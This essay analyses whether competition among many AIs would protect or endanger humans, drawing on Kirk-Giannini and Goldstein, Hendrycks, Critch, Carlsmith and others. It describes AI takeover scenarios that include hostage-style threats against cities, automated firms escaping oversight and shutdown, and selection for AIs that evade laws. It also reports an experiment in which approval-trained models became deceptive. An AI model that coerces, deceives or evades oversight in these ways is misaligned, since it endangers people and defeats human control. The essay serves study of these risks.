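If one AI system cares about people, a rival that is otherwise indifferent to them could gain by threatening them. It might demand half of the defender's chips in return for not poisoning a city's water. The defender could refuse, as some governments refuse to pay kidnappers, but a rival that doubted the defender's resolve might carry out the threat to test it.

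If it came to a fight, the result would depend on the defender's share of power and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much force it takes to attack something compared with protecting it. Suppose each of ten AIs has 100 units of force, and the defender uses 30 to guard human cities. If an attacker needs three times the defending force, it must send 90 units and keep only 10 against its other rivals, so rivalry helps people a great deal. If it needs only a third of the defending force, it can send 10 units and keep 90.

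People are unusually hard to guard because they are fragile, live all over the planet and can't be restored from a backup. Suppose each of the other nine AIs releases one deadly virus a year, and the defender has a 99% chance of stopping each virus. It would have a 91% chance of stopping them all in the first year, but only about a 40% chance over ten years. Most of those AIs would presumably have no reason to do this, but even one that did would endanger people.

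The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first powerful AI prepares an attack on the second. The attack works if it is ready before the second AI, which starts later, has prepared a defence. The same reasoning applies to an attack on people. A defender that starts late has to prepare faster than the attacker. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the defender starts 10 days late and needs 25 days, the attack comes first.

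Even an AI that successfully defends people might not give them what they want. It might care for them by keeping everyone healthy and indoors. People could survive and live comfortably but have no political control.

### Many AIs or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think people would be safer with many AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people could join coalitions with them, as small states do with larger ones. People could then survive even if most AIs did not care about them, as long as a "critical mass" did.

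The offence-defence balance also determines whether friendly AIs can protect people if they make up only a tenth of the population. If they can't, a large population would reliably contain too few of them, and people would do better to gamble on a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that a long war among AIs could kill human bystanders, and they call their preference for many AIs tentative.

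The 2022 dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* reaches the same conclusion by comparing one AI with many in three cases. In the worst case, no AI cares about people. In the best case, all of them do, and the dissertation argues that having several still helps because a well-meaning AI can do harm. An AI that wanted to make people happy might keep them permanently drugged, like the citizens of *Brave New World*. Nobody could stop it if it ruled alone, but several AIs could agree on limits in advance and punish any that overstepped them.

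In the intermediate case, some AIs serve people and others work against them. The dissertation predicts that people would join the friendly AIs, get rid of the hostile ones and convert those in between. It acknowledges that people could lose, but argues that a chance to fight is better than waiting to see what a single ruler does.

The argument about well-meaning mistakes is good, and it doesn't depend on AIs being hostile to each other. The argument about the intermediate case is weaker. The dissertation defines competition as a situation in which no AI can destroy or control another, so the friendly side would need a coalition much stronger than any one AI, and the hostile side could form one too. The dissertation also compares one AI with many within each case, but doesn't address whether competition makes the bad cases more likely.

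Millidge considers this in his account of a world of many AIs, published in January 2026. He leans towards expecting such a world to last, because companies are close together in the race, more research effort seems to bring diminishing returns, and weaker AIs can unite against a leader. He compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the largest empire grows fastest but human players gang up on it before it wins.

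He sees advantages for people in having many AIs rather than one. If one AI were going to rule permanently, its developers would have to get its values right the first time. With many AIs, they could learn from the faults of the early ones and build better ones later. A few dangerous AIs would not be a catastrophe if most AIs were well disposed and attack was no easier than defence, just as the many criminals in human societies don't usually take over.

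However, Millidge also thinks a friendly majority could disappear. The friendly AIs could lose ground to AIs that devote no resources to people, and their own values may also change as they learn from each other. He argues that even random drift would almost always move their values away from human interests, because only a few sets of values are good for people.

He also points out an awkward consequence for safety work. Better computer security makes it harder for a dangerous AI to take over the world, but it also makes it harder for a friendly AI to get rid of dangerous rivals, so the friendly AI may have to compete with them indefinitely.

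### What caring costs

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One grows by 10% per period. The other grows by 9%, because it spends the difference on people. After 100 periods, the caring AI holds

1.09^100 / (1.09^100 + 1.10^100) ≈ 29%

of their combined resources. After 200 periods it holds 14%, and after 500 about 1%. It hasn't become poor, since after 100 periods it has more than 5,500 times what it started with. It could feed people more easily than ever, but defending them depends on its strength compared with its rival's.

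This decline happens because the caring AI spends a fixed proportion of its wealth on people. If it spent a fixed amount instead, its share would level off. Suppose both AIs start with 1,000 units and the caring one spends 10 units on people every period. It still grows by 9% in the first period, but 10 units soon become a tiny fraction of its wealth. After 100 periods it holds about 47% of the two AIs' combined wealth, and its share hardly falls after that.

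The resources needed to feed and house the present population are much closer to fixed, because people don't eat more when the AIs grow richer. Protecting people could take more and more resources, because the AI defending them has to keep up with its rivals' weapons, but it would need most of those defences for itself anyway.

A caring AI could also invest everything until there was nothing left to claim, and only then use its half to make people happy. This suits an AI that cares about future generations better than it suits people alive now, who would still need food in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to keep everyone alive and reasonably comfortable now, and leave resource-intensive luxuries for later.

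So caring about people need not be a serious handicap in the long run. The dangerous time is probably early on, when AIs are still short of land and electricity and 1% more growth could decide which of them survives.

### Selection for selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would gradually remove AIs that care about people. Natural selection occurs, with or without DNA, whenever individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet these three conditions, and might go through many generations in the time people need for one.

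He gives the example of two companies' AIs, one ordered never to break the law and the other ordered not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also profit from crime. Customers and investors prefer the more profitable AI, and other companies copy it. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Male lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense, because the cubs' mothers are then ready to mate again sooner.

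Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that AIs would extend it to people. Animals return favours, and people would eventually have none to offer AIs. Animals also help relatives, but a human is more closely related to a cow than to any AI. Groups whose members help each other can outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs would do better without human members. He puts more hope in rewards for good behaviour, something like a conscience built into each AI, and alliances of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones.

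An AI that cares about people could copy itself exactly and so make sure its copies care too, which animals can't do because they can't choose their offspring's genes. Its concern would survive unchanged as long as the AI did. Selection could still shrink its share, as in the example of the two AIs, but how fast would depend on how much of a disadvantage caring was. Customers can also select for kindness. A hospital would pay more for an AI that never lied to patients, if it could identify one.

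### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition kills everyone although no AI attacks. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and robot-run manufacturing start to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years, they replace nearly all their employees, who leave with generous pensions.

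For a while, life is wonderful. Goods are extremely cheap, so nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies settle their accounts in digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the AIs are serving people or keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep expanding until they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

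Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the bank version, countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. All the versions end the same way. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one person.

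If Critch is right, one company that cared about people could do little. If it slowed down to save the water supply, its competitors would take its customers and the water would run out anyway. He therefore wants agreements that reduce the pressure to compete, as well as AIs with better values.

But it is hard to see why an AI that really cared about its shareholders would let them suffocate. It could compete as hard for oxygen as for steel, and warn its board long before either ran short. The story makes more sense if the AIs care only approximately, or if each board has told its AI to stop asking for approval because getting it took too long. Then every board would like all the companies to slow down, but none would risk going first. The problem would be a failure to reach an agreement, which AIs that cared about people should be eager to help negotiate.

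### Whether good values can compete

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the problem more generally in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He has no doubt that AIs will eventually beat people at nearly every kind of work, but human values could still survive. Parents who aren't good at fighting can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard, who does the work while the parents decide what it is for. People might rely on AIs in the same way.

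Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that writers on competition often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so both gain if they can agree to stop. The harder problem arises if one side has an advantage because of what it values. Many people assume that this can't happen, because an AI with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources. Even against an AI that wants paperclips, it could follow the same strategy and behave differently only when it used the resources it had gained. Carlsmith calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Christiano, and the idea that an AI can postpone the sacrifices that caring requires relies on it.

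He gives several reasons to doubt it. An AI with good values may refuse to lie or to use a plan that causes suffering. It may lose time wondering whether a plan is right. It may also have to protect frail human bodies, while its rival has nothing comparable to lose.

His most extreme example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn everything in a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted paperclips wouldn't do this, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. No one could bargain with the locust-like AI to prevent this waste, because it wouldn't consider the burning wasteful.

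One reader commented on the talk that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. If so, locusts could grab empty galaxies but not occupied ones, and the reader expected them to destroy only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident about this, which surprises him. The estimate is little more than a guess about galaxies, and people who share one planet with all the rivals can't count on the same advantage.

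The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from building locusts, or to limit how fast AIs may grow and arm themselves. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening, because whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or halt all progress. People would also be relying on the enforcer more than on rivalry, since an enforcer strong enough to hold back every AI would be close to ruling them.

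### Models trained to win an audience

Experiments can test part of this argument, namely whether training an AI to beat its competitors makes it treat people worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that everyone would like to escape.

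A model received a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages based on it. GPT-4o mini then played 20 readers with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

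Afterwards, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new examples per task. They used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading statements. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
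| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more persuasive and, in five of the six cases, less truthful. One told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Their election statements became more populist, and their social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time.

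But most of the increases are small, and some may be noise. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of those runs Llama's rate of misleading sales pitches was identical before and after training. When they described the simulated readers by age, income and education instead of by personality, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but false statements in election messages didn't increase on average. The most convincing result is for Qwen's social media posts, in which false statements nearly tripled with the original readers and rose by 77% with the new ones.

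The simulated readers also couldn't look anything up. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case can return it and leave a bad review, so a company competing for repeat business might lose sales over some of these lies. And a company with no competitors could train its model the same way if it wanted to sell more. The experiment tests the effect of rewarding a model for approval, which competition gives companies a stronger reason to do.

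Rules can limit this. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to use it to train one of the company's models, though they found no similar restriction on sales or social media. They expect that AIs may soon do much of people's shopping. Sellers would then train their models to persuade other AIs, and a human customer's dislike of being misled would matter only if the AI doing the shopping shared it.
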